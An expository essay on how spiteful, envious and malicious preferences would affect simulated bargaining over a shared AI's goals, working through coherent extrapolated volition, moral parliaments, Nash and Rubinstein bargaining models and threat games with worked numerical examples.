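# Spiteful and envious preferences in bargaining over a shared AI's objectives

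## Bargaining over a shared AI's goals, and what spite and envy are

If one AI became powerful enough to shape everyone's future, people would have to settle what it should aim at. Some researchers have proposed that the AI simulate a bargain, in which it works out what each person would want on reflection and then looks for terms they could all accept. In a world of three people, suppose Ana wants room for a large family, Cora wants to build telescopes, and Ben wants a comfortable life. Ben also wants Cora to fail, even if her failure brings him nothing else. Between Ana and Cora, the bargain is about dividing resources. Once Ben joins, the procedure has to either treat Cora's failure as a benefit he may bargain for or disregard his wish for it. If his wish counts, the others may end up giving him something in exchange for dropping it.

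Economists and philosophers call wishes like Ben's antisocial preferences, which include spite, envy, sadism, malice and resentment. How these preferences affect the outcome depends on how the proposed bargain works.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), by the early AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004). It would have an AI do what people would want if they knew more, reasoned faster and were closer to the people they would like to be, wherever different people's corrected wishes agree. A person's volition can differ from their stated choice. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, his volition is for box B.

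In a darker example, Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. The AI inspects Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and made up the explanation afterwards. It also finds that Fred thinks hatred never justifies killing and hopes one day to hate nobody. With the hatred reduced, Fred would be horrified at his earlier self, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. This result depends on Fred's own wish to stop hating, so it would not extend to someone who thought it all through and stood by the hatred. Yudkowsky hoped that extrapolation would bring out the better side of human nature, but was not sure it would.

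Extrapolated people may disagree about much else. Yudkowsky measures agreement by the strength and clarity of preferences as well as by numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Where no agreement emerges, the AI should mostly not intervene. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later outline of the proposal, describes people who all want to survive but differ about pizza toppings. The AI protects their lives and lets them choose their own toppings. Staying out is harder when two people want incompatible things from the same resources. If they want different juices but only one can be brought, the outline suggests a juice that one person likes and the other can tolerate, with something like a coin flip to decide whose preference is favored.

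How much disagreement would survive reflection is an open question. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives reasons to expect a lot of it. People now agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy partly because these help with almost any goal. Once technology makes them plentiful, people will turn to what they value for its own sake, and a life designed to maximise pleasure may look nothing like one designed to satisfy preferences. The essay compares reflection to walking: two people who leave the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Superintelligent advisers could correct errors of fact and logic, but people with different starting points might still reach different conclusions.

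The walking comparison assumes that people's values would not converge on reflection, which a believer in convergence would deny. But the case for bargaining requires only that some conflicts remain after reflection. Forethought sees trade and compromise between people with partly different values as a more likely route to a very good future than full agreement.

### The moral parliament

For conflicts of this sort, Arbital points to a model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom presented as joint work with Toby Ord in *Moral uncertainty* (2009). They meant it for a single person who does not know which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to the probability the person assigns it. The delegates bargain, then vote, and the person does what they decide. Suppose someone assigns 90% probability to egoism and 10% to utilitarianism, the view that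 one should maximize total happiness. The parliament would mostly vote for selfish acts, but the utilitarian delegates could trade away their influence on small matters to win on a large one. The person might then give part of their income to research on preventing human extinction and otherwise live for themselves.

Under ordinary majority voting, the egoist delegates would have no reason to trade. To give them one, Bostrom would have them act as if each option's chance of winning equaled its share of the votes. The option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates do not know this. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, call the rule the delegates imagine proportional chances voting. Because even a few votes shift the odds under this rule, a large majority has a reason to offer concessions to a small minority.

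In their worked example, Kira is ordering dinner. Her parliament has 40 delegates for the view that only human welfare matters, 30 for the welfare of vertebrates, 10 for the welfare of all animals and 20 for a flat ban on pork. The largest bloc favours the pork pie, and 50 delegates find linguine with clams permissible. But 60 delegates strongly oppose the pie, 10 strongly oppose the clams and none strongly oppose the lentil curry, so Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on curry. This is an informal judgement, since the example does not give the strength of each theory's preferences. They also acknowledge a serious defect in the approach, which is that over a series of separate choices, a parliament can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

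Spite can have more influence when delegates represent people instead of theories. Kira allots delegates to theories according to how much credence she thinks each deserves, so she would give few or none to a theory on which Cora's misery is good in itself. In a parliament of persons, Ben has as many delegates as Ana, and they represent all of his wishes, including any spiteful ones. Thomas Cederborg, who criticizes this combination of CEV with a moral parliament, calls it Parliamentarian CEV, or PCEV.

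Arbital's outline suggests that under such a procedure, a small group that strongly objects to animal cruelty should prevail, because few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence had met their other needs. This reasoning works as long as people who strongly want to cause harm are rare and have little leverage. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted Cederborg's point that such people would have a great deal of leverage if failed talks led to a lottery for absolute power.

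### Utility, disagreement and the Nash bargaining solution

Bargaining theory describes the negotiation more exactly, starting with a utility function that gives each outcome a number. A person prefers outcomes with higher numbers and values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' numbers. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, derived such functions from a few assumptions about consistency, for example that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so comparing two people's numbers doesn't show who feels more strongly. The assumptions also don't restrict what a person may care about, so Cora's failure can raise Ben's utility in the same way as a larger house.

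The feasible set contains every combination of utilities that the parties could reach by agreement, including agreements to draw lots. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off, by that party's own utility function, and makes nobody worse off. The parties are on the Pareto frontier when no Pareto improvement remains, so any further gain for one party makes another worse off.

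Usually, many points on the frontier are better for both parties than no deal, so the theory needs a way to choose among them. It uses the disagreement point, which is what each party gets, or is assumed to get, if they don't agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) argue in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* that this point is crucial because nobody will accept less than they would have without a deal, and because a party who gains little from a deal is in a stronger position to hold out.

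Write u₁ and u₂ for the two parties' utilities under an agreement, and d₁ and d₂ for their utilities at the disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible agreement, at least as good for both as disagreement, that makes this product as large as possible:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

With more than two parties, the product has more factors. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a weighted version, which raises each theory's gain to the power of the credence in that theory. In a parliament of people, equal weights would give each person the same formal standing.

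Nash derived the product from four conditions. No available agreement may be better for both parties than the solution. The solution must treat them alike when their situations are symmetrical, and it must stay the same if some options they would not have chosen are removed. It also must not depend on the scale used to measure each person's utility. The proof sets both disagreement utilities at zero and rescales the utilities so that the point with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No feasible point can then have utilities that sum to more than 2, because some mixture of that point with (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The whole feasible set therefore fits inside a symmetrical square with one side on the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. In that square, (1, 1) is the only symmetrical point that leaves no better agreement for both parties, so it must be the solution. Removing the options outside the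 original set does not change the solution, so (1, 1) is the solution there too.

Ana and Cora can divide 100 units of resources. Both are selfish, so each values only her own units, and each unit is worth one point of utility. Without a deal, both get nothing. If Ana takes x units, the product of their gains is x × (100 − x). A 90–10 split gives 900 and a 60–40 split gives 2,400. The rule picks the 50–50 split, which gives the maximum of 2,500.

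Now suppose Ana keeps 20 units if the talks fail, while Cora still gets nothing. The product becomes (x − 20) × (100 − x), which is largest when Ana takes 60 and Cora 40. Each gains 40 over disagreement. Ana gets ten more units than before because of her outside option, even if she never uses it. Her minimum acceptable share, the smallest share she prefers to disagreement, rises from just above zero to just above 20.

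Nash confined this model to cases in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Ben does not fit it, because good news for Cora lowers his utility whether or not he consents, and he might be able to harm her if the talks break down. In a simulated bargain, the delegates to an imaginary parliament cannot walk out, and as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe, there is no obvious fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. The designer therefore has to choose the disagreement point, which could be the worst available result for each party, a lottery that gives one party complete control, or something fixed from outside, such as the AI doing nothing.

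### Spite, envy and related preferences

Spite means valuing another party's loss for its own sake. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define it similarly in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict involving advanced AI. They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it has an intrinsic motive to frustrate other agents' preferences. Because the motive need only arise under some conditions, the definition includes people who wish harm only on those they think deserve it, or only on outsiders. The first three rows of the table follow their classification, and the last two add sadism and envy.

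| Preference | What the person values for its own sake | How it might look in Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized spite | The frustration of other people's wishes, whoever they are | He wants Ana and Cora both to fail |
| Vengefulness | Harm to people who, in his view, wronged him or broke a norm | Cora once cheated him, and he wants her to suffer a loss for it |
| Group hatred | Harm to members of a particular group | He wants astronomers to fail, and Cora is one |
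| Sadism | Another's suffering | He wants Cora to be in pain, whether or not her telescopes work |
| Envy | Not being worse off than a rival | He minds Cora's success once she has more than he does |

Sadism and spite often occur together, but a person can have one without the other. Ben might spitefully want Cora's telescopes to break after her death, when she could no longer suffer from it. Malice is the everyday word for ill will of any of these kinds. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on the measurement of dark traits, lists sadism, vengefulness and spitefulness among tendencies that mostly correlate positively with one another, so real people are unlikely to fit into just one of the rows.

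Some forms also seem to be more common than others. In a short survey of human behaviour, which they acknowledge is incomplete, Macé and colleagues describe a general, unconditional wish to do others great harm as rare and the wish to punish perceived wrongdoing as ubiquitous. They think that wishes to harm outsiders are more widespread than generalized spite and played a large part in historical genocides. If they are right, a bargain among all of humanity would include few people who want to harm everyone but a great many who want to harm particular people or groups.

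Envy has a longer philosophical history, and most writers treat it as an emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Envy* describes an envier, a rival and some good that the rival has and the envier lacks. The envier would rather neither of them had the good than that only the rival had it. The entry calls this the envious preference, and it is the part of envy that matters for bargaining. Philosophers dispute whether there is also a benign envy, in which someone painfully wants what the rival has but doesn't want the rival to lose it. A bargain can satisfy that desire by giving the good to both. Resentment differs from envy because it involves a moral complaint, though the entry notes that envious people are prone to find one.

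An envious person wants others to have less only while they have more than he does, whereas a spiteful person wants them to have less even when they are already behind him. Suppose Ben has 50 units whatever happens. If Cora will have either 20 or 40, a spiteful Ben prefers 20, but an envious Ben does not care because she has less than he does either way. If she will have either 60 or 80, Ben prefers 60 whether he is envious or spiteful. A selfish Ben is indifferent in both cases because his own share does not change.

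### Sincere wishes to harm and threats made for advantage

Plenty of harmful behaviour involves no antisocial preference. If Ben is indifferent to Cora, he might build over her observatory because he wants the land, but he would accept an equally good site elsewhere. If he is a hard bargainer, he may demand 70 of 100 units, leaving her 30, but he would not object if someone gave her another 10 without taking anything from him.

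Punishment is harder to classify. Macé and colleagues distinguish vengefulness from punishing for instrumental reasons, such as discouraging future cheating. A punisher who cares only about deterrence has no reason to act when nobody will learn of the punishment and the offender can never offend again. They cite a 2019 review by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand, which reports that people in economic games take revenge even on partners they know they will not meet again. It also reports that people setting a punishment attend more to whether it fits the offence than to whether it prevents future harm. Macé and colleagues think revenge probably evolved because it deterred attackers, but a person can inherit the desire for revenge without intending to deter anyone.

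Threats raise the same question of motive. Suppose that Ben bears Cora no ill will but threatens to wreck her telescopes unless she hands over 20 units. Wrecking them would take some effort and gain him nothing. If she hands over the units, he has no further interest in the telescopes, and if he were certain that she never would, he would have no reason to threaten her. The danger is that someone carries out a threat after it has failed. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, William MacAskill warns that carrying out threats could bring about the outcomes that many groups most want to avoid, and could even leave the future worse than nothing.

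If Ben hates Cora, he may make the threat in the same words, but he wants the telescopes wrecked. Her loss counts as a gain in his utility function, so if she refuses to pay, carrying out the threat may be no sacrifice. If she pays, the 20 units compensate him for leaving the telescopes intact. According to Macé and colleagues, a fight that destroys resources on both sides feels like less of a loss to a spiteful party, and victory feels more rewarding because the loser ends up with less.

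Strategic and sincere spite call for different remedies. Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences, and an AI that had modelled everyone's extrapolated wishes would come close to knowing them, so Ben could not gain by pretending to hate Cora. He might still gain from a binding threat if the procedure allowed one, but a rule that never rewarded threats would remove his motive to make one. Neither measure would change a sincere wish to harm her. The designers would have to give that wish weight, alter it beforehand, or find a reason to exclude it, such as the argument that a person's welfare does not include the misfortunes of others.

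A sincere preference can still have a strategic origin. Macé and colleagues point out that training or evolution might favour spite because it works as a commitment device. Others give way to an agent if they believe it will accept large losses to hurt them. The agent wants the harm, and would still want it after the advantage had disappeared, so it need not be bluffing or even calculating.

In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky calls agents "spoilants" if they prefer to invert other agents' utility functions "genuinely and not as a negotiating tactic". The definition also covers agents whose aims happen to produce what is worst for others. For example, someone whose faith called for a world that everyone else would find unbearable could be a spoilant without wishing anyone ill. Excluding spite from the bargain would not remove that person's demand.

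## How spite and envy change a division

Some of the trouble Ben could cause depends on what he might do to Cora if the talks failed, but it helps to look first only at what he wants. Suppose Ben and Cora are dividing a stock of resources, and both get nothing if they can't agree. Neither can choose a threat that would make failure worse for the other, so the disagreement point is zero for both. Any departure from an equal split then comes from their preferences.

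### Two models of ill will

Write b for Ben's share of the stock and c for Cora's, as fractions of the whole. If Ben is selfish, his utility is simply b. If he is spiteful, the simplest formula subtracts something for every unit that Cora gets:

u = b − s × c

The spite weight s is the amount of his own resources Ben would give up to stop Cora getting one unit. At s = 0.5, he would give up half a unit to destroy one of hers. The weight is the same whether she is ahead of him or far behind. Bolle and Otto's *Role-dependent Social Preferences* uses the same formula but lets the weight be positive or negative, so that it also covers people who are glad when others do well.

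The usual model of envy dates from 1999, when Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, set out to explain why people in experiments often turn down money. Their formula subtracts something only when Ben is behind:

u = b − α × (c − b) if Cora has more than Ben, and u = b if she does not

The envy weight α measures how much Ben minds each unit of the gap. The full model also has a guilt term, which lowers his utility when he is ahead. Without that term, the formula describes pure envy. Fehr and Schmidt assume that guilt is never stronger than envy. They meant the formula as a model of fairness, but it fits both a person who objects to unequal treatment and one who can't bear to be outdone. They also leave out people who enjoy being ahead, although they believe such people exist.

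The envy weight α and the spite weight s are on different scales. An envious Ben who is behind will give up one unit of his own only if Cora loses at least (1 + α)/α units. With strong envy, α = 4, that is 1.25 units. The threshold is always above one, because the gap between them would stay the same if each lost one unit. A spiteful Ben with s = 2 would give up a unit to destroy half a unit of hers. While he is behind, an envious Ben chooses exactly as a spiteful person with s = α/(1 + α) would, and that value is always below 1.

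### The smallest share each would accept

If Ben and Cora divide the whole stock, c is 1 − b. A spiteful Ben prefers a deal to no deal when b − s × (1 − b) is above zero. Solving for b gives his minimum acceptable share:

b = s/(1 + s)

He holds out for a third of the stock at s = 0.5, half at s = 1 and two thirds at s = 2.

For an envious Ben with less than half, the gap is 1 − 2b, so he prefers a deal when b − α × (1 − 2b) is above zero. His minimum acceptable share is

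b = α/(1 + 2α)

Fehr and Schmidt derived this threshold for the ultimatum game, in which one player makes a single offer and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Even modest envy produces a fairly high threshold, 20% at α = 1/3 and 30% at α = 0.75. But the threshold stays below 50% however large α becomes, because at an equal split Ben has nothing to envy and gains half the stock by accepting.

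A spiteful Ben with s above 1 refuses an equal split, because Cora's half bothers him more than his own half pleases him. This makes spite harder to accommodate than envy. Ben would accept half no matter how envious he was, but someone designing the bargain would need to know how spiteful he was to be sure he would accept it.

### What one spiteful party gains

If Cora is selfish and Ben is spiteful, the product of gains that the Nash bargaining solution maximizes is

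(b − s × (1 − b)) × (1 − b)

The product is zero when Ben gets his minimum acceptable share, s/(1 + s), and zero again when he gets everything. Between those points it traces a symmetrical hump, so its peak lies halfway:

b = ½ × (1 + s/(1 + s)) = (1 + 2s)/(2 + 2s)

The table gives the results for several weights, with the figures for an envious Ben alongside. In both cases, Cora is selfish.

| Weight (s or α) | Spiteful Ben's minimum | Spiteful Ben's Nash share | Envious Ben's minimum | Envious Ben's Nash share |
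|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 33% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 83% | 40% | 50% |
| 4 | 80% | 90% | 44% | 50% |

Spite raises Ben's share because he needs compensation for every unit that Cora gets. At s = 1, each unit of hers cancels one of his, so he needs a matching unit just to be as satisfied as he would be with no deal. Out of 100 units, Cora gets 25 and Ben gets 75, of which 25 offset hers and 50 are his net gain. His net gain is also 50 at every other weight, including s = 0. Spite therefore gives Ben more resources and leaves Cora worse off, but Ben is no more satisfied, measured in his own resources.

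Being spiteful could still help a party who wanted resources. Bolle and Otto suggest that people take on different preferences in different bargaining roles because this protects them from bad deals, and they expect spite to be common when two people bargain. They reanalyzed an experiment in which one player had a much better fallback than the other. Assuming a spite weight of 0.7 to 1.2 for the weaker player and 0.2 to 0.7 for the stronger described the results fairly well. But they chose those ranges after seeing the results, so the reanalysis shows only that spite could explain the bargains.

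Tang and Xu (2025), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games with δ-Rationality*, derive the same division in a different way. They treat a player's payoff as a weighted sum of a "rational value" and a "distortion value", where the weight on the rational value, δ, is the player's degree of rationality. In their example, two players divide $100. The rational value is a player's own money, and the distortion value is that money minus the other player's. The weighted sum is therefore the player's own money minus (1 − δ) times the other's, which is linear spite with s = 1 − δ. Tang and Xu call this jealousy, but their formula applies it whether a player is ahead or behind.

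In their solution, the "less rational" player gets more money. They also mistakenly say that agreement becomes impossible if either player's δ falls to zero. With δ = 0 for one player and δ = 1 for the other, their own formula gives a split of $75 to $25, the same as the table's figure for s = 1. When the weights are limited to values between 0 and 1, agreement fails only if both are zero.

Tang and Xu propose using the full payoff to predict what players will do and the rational value alone to judge how well off they end up. Measured by rational value, a spiteful player with s = 1 takes $25 from the other player, and their combined total stays the same.

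In a founder's account of a failed AI start-up, an investor who held 20% of the company asked for 80% in exchange for one yuan, and shareholders with more than two thirds of the votes chose to liquidate the company. The founder wondered whether the investor had opposed him just for the sake of opposing him. That may be so, but a selfish investor who demanded too much could have acted the same way, and the account gives only the founder's side.

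### When both parties are spiteful

Now give Cora a spite weight as well, and call it t. Her minimum acceptable share is t/(1 + t). There is room for a deal only if the two minimums add up to less than the whole stock, and a little algebra reduces this condition to

s × t < 1

If the condition holds, the Nash solution gives each party their minimum and half of whatever remains. With s = 2 and t = 0.4, Ben needs at least 66.7 units out of 100 and Cora at least 28.6, which leaves 4.8 to divide. Ben gets 69 and Cora gets 31. If Cora becomes slightly more spiteful, so that t = 0.6, she needs at least 37.5. The two minimums then add up to more than 100, so both parties get nothing.

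Up to the threshold, spite shifts resources from one party to the other without wasting any. Past the threshold, the parties lose the whole stock. An observer who saw only the agreed divisions might miss this danger. If Ben and Cora are equally spiteful, they split the stock 50–50 at every weight below 1, just as selfish people would. But at a weight of 0.9, each values the deal at only 5 units, compared with 50 if they were selfish, so even a little trouble in negotiating could put them off. At a weight of 1, whatever pleases one displeases the other by the same amount, so they have nothing to bargain about.

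### One target and many enemies

A bargain over a shared AI would have many parties, and the effect of spite depends on whom they hate. Suppose Ana, who is selfish, joins the talks, and Ben spites only Cora. The product to maximize is now (b − s × c) × a × c, where a is Ana's share. Each unit for Cora still requires s units for Ben, so it uses 1 + s units of the stock. The Nash solution allots a third of the stock to each party's gain. At s = 1, Ana gets 33 units out of 100, as she would if nobody were spiteful. Ben gets 50 and Cora gets 17, so the extra units Ben gets through spite all come from Cora's share.

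Weak hatred can greatly reduce a person's share if enough people feel it. Suppose 100 people are dividing 100 units, and each would get one unit if nobody were spiteful. But 50 of them mind each unit that goes to Cora a tenth as much as they would mind losing one of their own. Each unit for her then requires 0.1 units of compensation for each of the 50, or 5 in all, so giving her one unit uses up 6. Cora ends up with a sixth of a unit, 83% less than she would have had, while the people who dislike her get about 1.02 units each, a gain of less than 2%.

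This pattern is worrying because Macé and colleagues think ill will toward particular groups is much more common than ill will toward everyone. In these models, a disliked minority can do badly even if nobody hates its members very much.

The effect of generalized spite depends on whether it responds to other people's total gains or their average gain. Suppose it responds to the total, and one of the 100 people has a weight of 1, meaning he minds every unit that anyone else gets as much as he values his own. He gets 50.5 units, and the other 99 people get half a unit each. If all 100 people were spiteful in this way, even a weight just above 0.01 would rule out agreement, since their minimum acceptable shares would add up to more than the stock. But spite might instead respond to the average, as envy does in Fehr and Schmidt's model, which divides the total by the number of other people.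 In that case, one spiteful person with a weight of 1 gets about 2 units, and equally spiteful people can agree at any weight below 1, as two people can. The theory doesn't settle which version is more realistic, and with billions of parties the difference would be enormous.

### Why envy leaves an equal split alone

When a unit of resources is worth the same to everyone, envy has no effect on the Nash solution. Among selfish parties, the equal split has the largest product of gains. Envy lowers a party's utility only when someone else has more, so it leaves the product at the equal split unchanged and can't raise the product of any other division. The equal split therefore still has the largest product, however envious each party is. The same argument works for guilt, and for any number of parties.

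Birkeland and Tungodden (2013), in *Fairness motivation in bargaining*, reach a similar result with a different formula. In their model, each party considers a certain share fair, and loses utility in proportion to the square of the gap between that share and the one he gets. When both parties consider half fair, this loss does not affect the Nash solution.

People can also disagree about what is fair. In one of Birkeland and Tungodden's examples, two people earned money together. One produced more, and the other's output sold at a better price. The first thinks he deserves 80% because of his work, and the second thinks he deserves 75% because of what his work earned. If both put a weight of 8 on fairness, the first refuses anything below 54% and the second anything below 50%, so they can't agree. Someone who thinks he deserves more than half can refuse an equal split, which an ordinary envier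 never does.

An experiment they describe suggests that such standards matter. Participants typed text for money at randomly assigned prices, then bargained in pairs over their joint earnings. All 15 pairs with the same output and price split the money equally. Of the 97 pairs that differed in output or price, 51% settled on an unequal division.

Envy also changes the result when one party benefits more than the other from the same resources. Suppose the whole stock would keep Ben in comfort for 1,000 years and Cora, who needs less, for 3,000. If both are selfish, they still split the stock equally, because the Nash solution does not depend on the scale of each person's utility. Ben gets 500 years and Cora gets 1,500.

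If Ben now envies Cora her extra years, with α = 1, his utility while he is behind is b − (3c − b), and he refuses any deal that gives him less than 60% of the stock. The product of gains rises until he has 75%, when both have 0.75, or 750 years. Beyond that point he has nothing left to envy, so the bargain gives him no more. The total has fallen from 2 to 1.5, because a quarter of the stock has moved from Cora, who could live on it for 750 years, to Ben, who can live on it for 250.

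Any α of 0.5 or more gives this same result, while α = 0.25 gives Ben about 69% of the stock. Envy can move the parties to equality but not past it. If Ben were spiteful instead, and minded each of Cora's years as much as he valued one of his own, he would get 87.5% of the stock and live for 875 years. Cora would live for 375 years, and the total would fall to 1.25.

In this example, Ben compares years. If he compared resources, he would be content with the equal split he started with. A simulated bargain would have to use the same measure that an envious person uses to compare himself with others.

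Envy has this influence because Ben can veto the deal and so bring Cora down to his own level. Fehr and Schmidt analyze a market game in which no seller has such a veto. Several sellers each offer a single buyer a share of the gains from one sale, and the buyer may take the best offer. However envious the sellers are, at least two of them offer the buyer everything, because a seller who offered less would lose the sale to a rival and the outcome would still be unequal. When other researchers ran this game in four countries, with nine sellers in each game, the buyer was getting nearly everything after five or six rounds.

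Fehr and Schmidt then imagine a rule change that lets the chosen seller withdraw at the last moment and destroy the gains. An envious seller might do that, so the buyer may prefer a moderate offer to the highest one. When a bargain requires unanimous consent, every party can block it in a similar way.

### Taking turns to make offers

The Nash solution picks an agreement without describing how the parties bargain. In a 1982 model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, they take turns making offers. Ben proposes a division, and if Cora refuses, she proposes one in the next round. Each round of delay reduces the value of the stock to a fraction p of what it was. If both are selfish, Ben offers Cora just enough that she gains nothing by waiting, which is p times what she would get as the proposer. If b is the proposer's share, then 1 − b = p × b, so Ben gets 1/(1 + p). At p = 0.5, he gets 67% of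 the stock. As delay destroys less of the value and p approaches 1, the split approaches 50–50.

Kohler (2012), in *Envy can promote more equal division in alternating-offer bargaining*, adds envy to this model. If Cora accepts less than half, she suffers from envy, so Ben has to offer her more. If she refuses, she becomes the proposer, gets the larger share and has nothing to envy. Setting the two options equal, with the same α for both parties, gives Ben

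b = (1 + α)/(1 + 2α + p)

At p = 0.5 and α = 1, the party that goes first gets 57%, compared with 67% without envy. Stronger envy moves the split even closer to equal, and the parties still agree in the first round.

This is consistent with the Nash solution, which envy does not change. As p approaches 1, the split approaches 50–50 at any level of envy, even if only one party is envious. Envy affects the division in Kohler's model because the parties lose value by delaying, which gives the first mover an advantage that envy counteracts.

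Kohler compares the model with earlier experiments. When a refusal cut the stock to a sixth of its value, or left only a one-in-six chance that the game would continue, a selfish first player should have demanded 86%. The actual first players asked for 55% to 57% on average. Envy can explain this, although a habit of sharing equally would too.

One-sided envy can make the division less equal. Suppose that only Ben, who makes the first offer, is envious, with α = 1 and p = 0.5. He gets 73%, more than the 67% he would get if he were selfish. He feels no envy at this division because he has the larger share, but his envy weakens Cora's position. If she refused, she would have to offer him about 45% in the next round to get him to accept, whereas a selfish Ben would accept 33%. Refusing is therefore worth less to her, so she accepts a smaller share now.

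Ben does better than a selfish first mover only if he is much more envious than Cora. When his α is 1, hers must be below 1/6. His share never falls below half, but it drops to 55% if only Cora is envious, with α = 1.

Kohler and Schlag (2017), in *Inequality aversion causes equal or unequal division in alternating-offer bargaining*, bring back the guilt term from Fehr and Schmidt's model, with weight β. When both parties have the same preferences, the one who goes first gets

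b = (1 + α − β × p)/(1 + 2α + p × (1 − 2β))

This split is less equal than the one selfish parties would reach only if α is smaller than β × p. When p is again 0.5, β is 0.4 and there is no envy, the first mover gets 73%, even though both parties dislike being ahead. If Cora refused, she would get the larger share in the next round, but guilt would reduce her enjoyment of it, so she accepts less now. Once β passes 0.5, the split abruptly becomes equal, because each party would rather give a unit away than keep it while ahead.

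In the unequal case, guilt is stronger than envy, which Fehr and Schmidt's assumption rules out. Kohler and Schlag point out that researchers may want to relax this assumption to allow for people who also care about others' welfare. When the parties are equally envious and feel no guilt, envy always moves the split closer to equality.

Ill will has a larger effect when it makes delay itself enjoyable. In Guha (2016), *Malice in the Rubinstein bargaining game*, a malicious party gets a fixed bonus, κ, in every round in which the other party has received nothing. With p = 0.5, κ = 0.2 and a total stock worth 1, the first mover's share falls from 67% to 40% if only the second mover is malicious, which makes going first a disadvantage. If only the first mover is malicious, the first mover gets 80%. If both are equally malicious, the first mover gets 53%, which is closer to an equal split.

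In this model, endless disagreement is worth more than zero to a malicious party, because its bonuses add up to κ/(1 − p), or 0.4 in the example. Guha therefore limits κ to less than 1 − p. Above that limit, a malicious party would rather hold out forever than accept any division that left the other with something. Patience removes the effect of envy but makes this kind of malice more dangerous. At p = 0.9, a bonus of 0.1 per round is enough to prevent a deal.

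### Minding how others feel

In the formulas so far, Ben minds what Cora has. He might instead mind how satisfied she is. If Cora is spiteful too, then each one's satisfaction depends on the other's.

Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, show how to solve such circles. Suppose that Ben's utility is his share minus s times Cora's utility, and that hers is her share minus t times his. Substituting one equation into the other gives

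u = (b − s × c)/(1 − s × t)

for Ben, and the corresponding expression for Cora. This is the earlier spite formula divided by a constant, so the division doesn't change. With both weights at 0.5, for example, both utilities are a third larger, and the split is still 50–50.

The solution makes sense only if s × t is below 1, which is also the condition for a deal between two spiteful parties. If s × t is above 1, the denominator is negative, and the formula implies that Ben loses utility when his own share grows. Heifetz and colleagues exclude such cases, in which each round of feeling about the other's feelings is stronger than the last.

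In a group of three or more, someone who cares how satisfied the others are can have a stake in the fortunes of people he has no feelings about. Suppose that Ben is indifferent to Ana but spiteful toward Cora, and loses a point of utility for each point she gains. Cora is fond of Ana and gains half a point for each point Ana gains. Ben then loses half a point whenever Ana gains one, because her gain pleases Cora. If Cora disliked Ana to the same degree, Ben would want Ana to do well. To predict how Ben would bargain over Ana's share, a designer would need to know how Cora felt about Ana.

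## Threats to harm the other side if talks fail

So far, failed talks have left Ben and Cora with nothing. Suppose instead that each can decide what to do if they don't agree. Ben might threaten to spend some of his resources wrecking Cora's telescopes, and Cora might threaten to hurt him in return. People could make such threats outside a simulated bargain with whatever means they have, but inside one the designer would have to allow them, for example by having the AI carry out whatever each party had threatened.

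### Nash's threat game

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier theory to cover threats. Each party first commits to a threat. They tell each other their threats, and then each demands a level of utility. If some agreement meets both demands, they get what they demanded. Otherwise, both must carry out their threats. The pair of threats fixes the disagreement point, and the settlement is the Nash bargaining solution measured from that point. Both parties can foresee this, so each picks the threat that will bring it the best settlement, given the other's threat.

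The arithmetic is simplest when both parties are selfish and can pay each other in units that they value equally. Write T for the total they can share, d₁ for what Ben would have if both threats went ahead, and d₂ for what Cora would have. The Nash solution gives each the same gain over disagreement, so Ben receives

(T + d₁ − d₂)/2

and Cora receives the rest. Ben can therefore profit by making failure worse for himself, as long as he makes it even worse for her. With 100 units to share and no threats, each gets 50. If Ben threatens to wreck the telescopes, which would cost him 1 unit and Cora 5, then d₁ is −1 and d₂ is −5. He now receives 52, two more than before, and the telescopes survive.

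If Cora answers with an equally damaging threat, the split returns to 50–50, but each of them would now lose 6 units if talks failed. Neither has an incentive to back down alone, because whoever did so would get only 48.

A threat can leave its victim worse off than if the two sides had never negotiated. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) gives an example in which two players each get a payoff of 3 if they pursue only their own interests. Bargaining from that point would give each of them 4. But if one threatens to accept 2 instead of 3 to push the other down to −3, the settlement gives 4.75 to the threatener and 2.5 to the victim.

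### When a threat is believable

In Nash's bargaining model, players must carry out their threats if talks fail. In *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the economist John Harsanyi explains that this is part of what makes the game "cooperative", because the players can make irrevocable threats as well as enforceable agreements. Real threats are often less convincing. Ellsberg (1968) points out in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* that carrying out a threat usually harms the person who made it or is irrational, which makes the threat implausible from the start.

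Once Cora has refused to pay, a selfish Ben has no reason to spend a unit on wrecking her telescopes, and if she knows this, she can ignore his threat. To make it credible, he needs a way to commit himself to carrying it out. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, a discussion of what makes extortion likely, mentions that someone might show commitment by carrying out part of the threat. An AI that carried out every threat when talks failed would make threats credible even from people who had no wish to hurt anyone.

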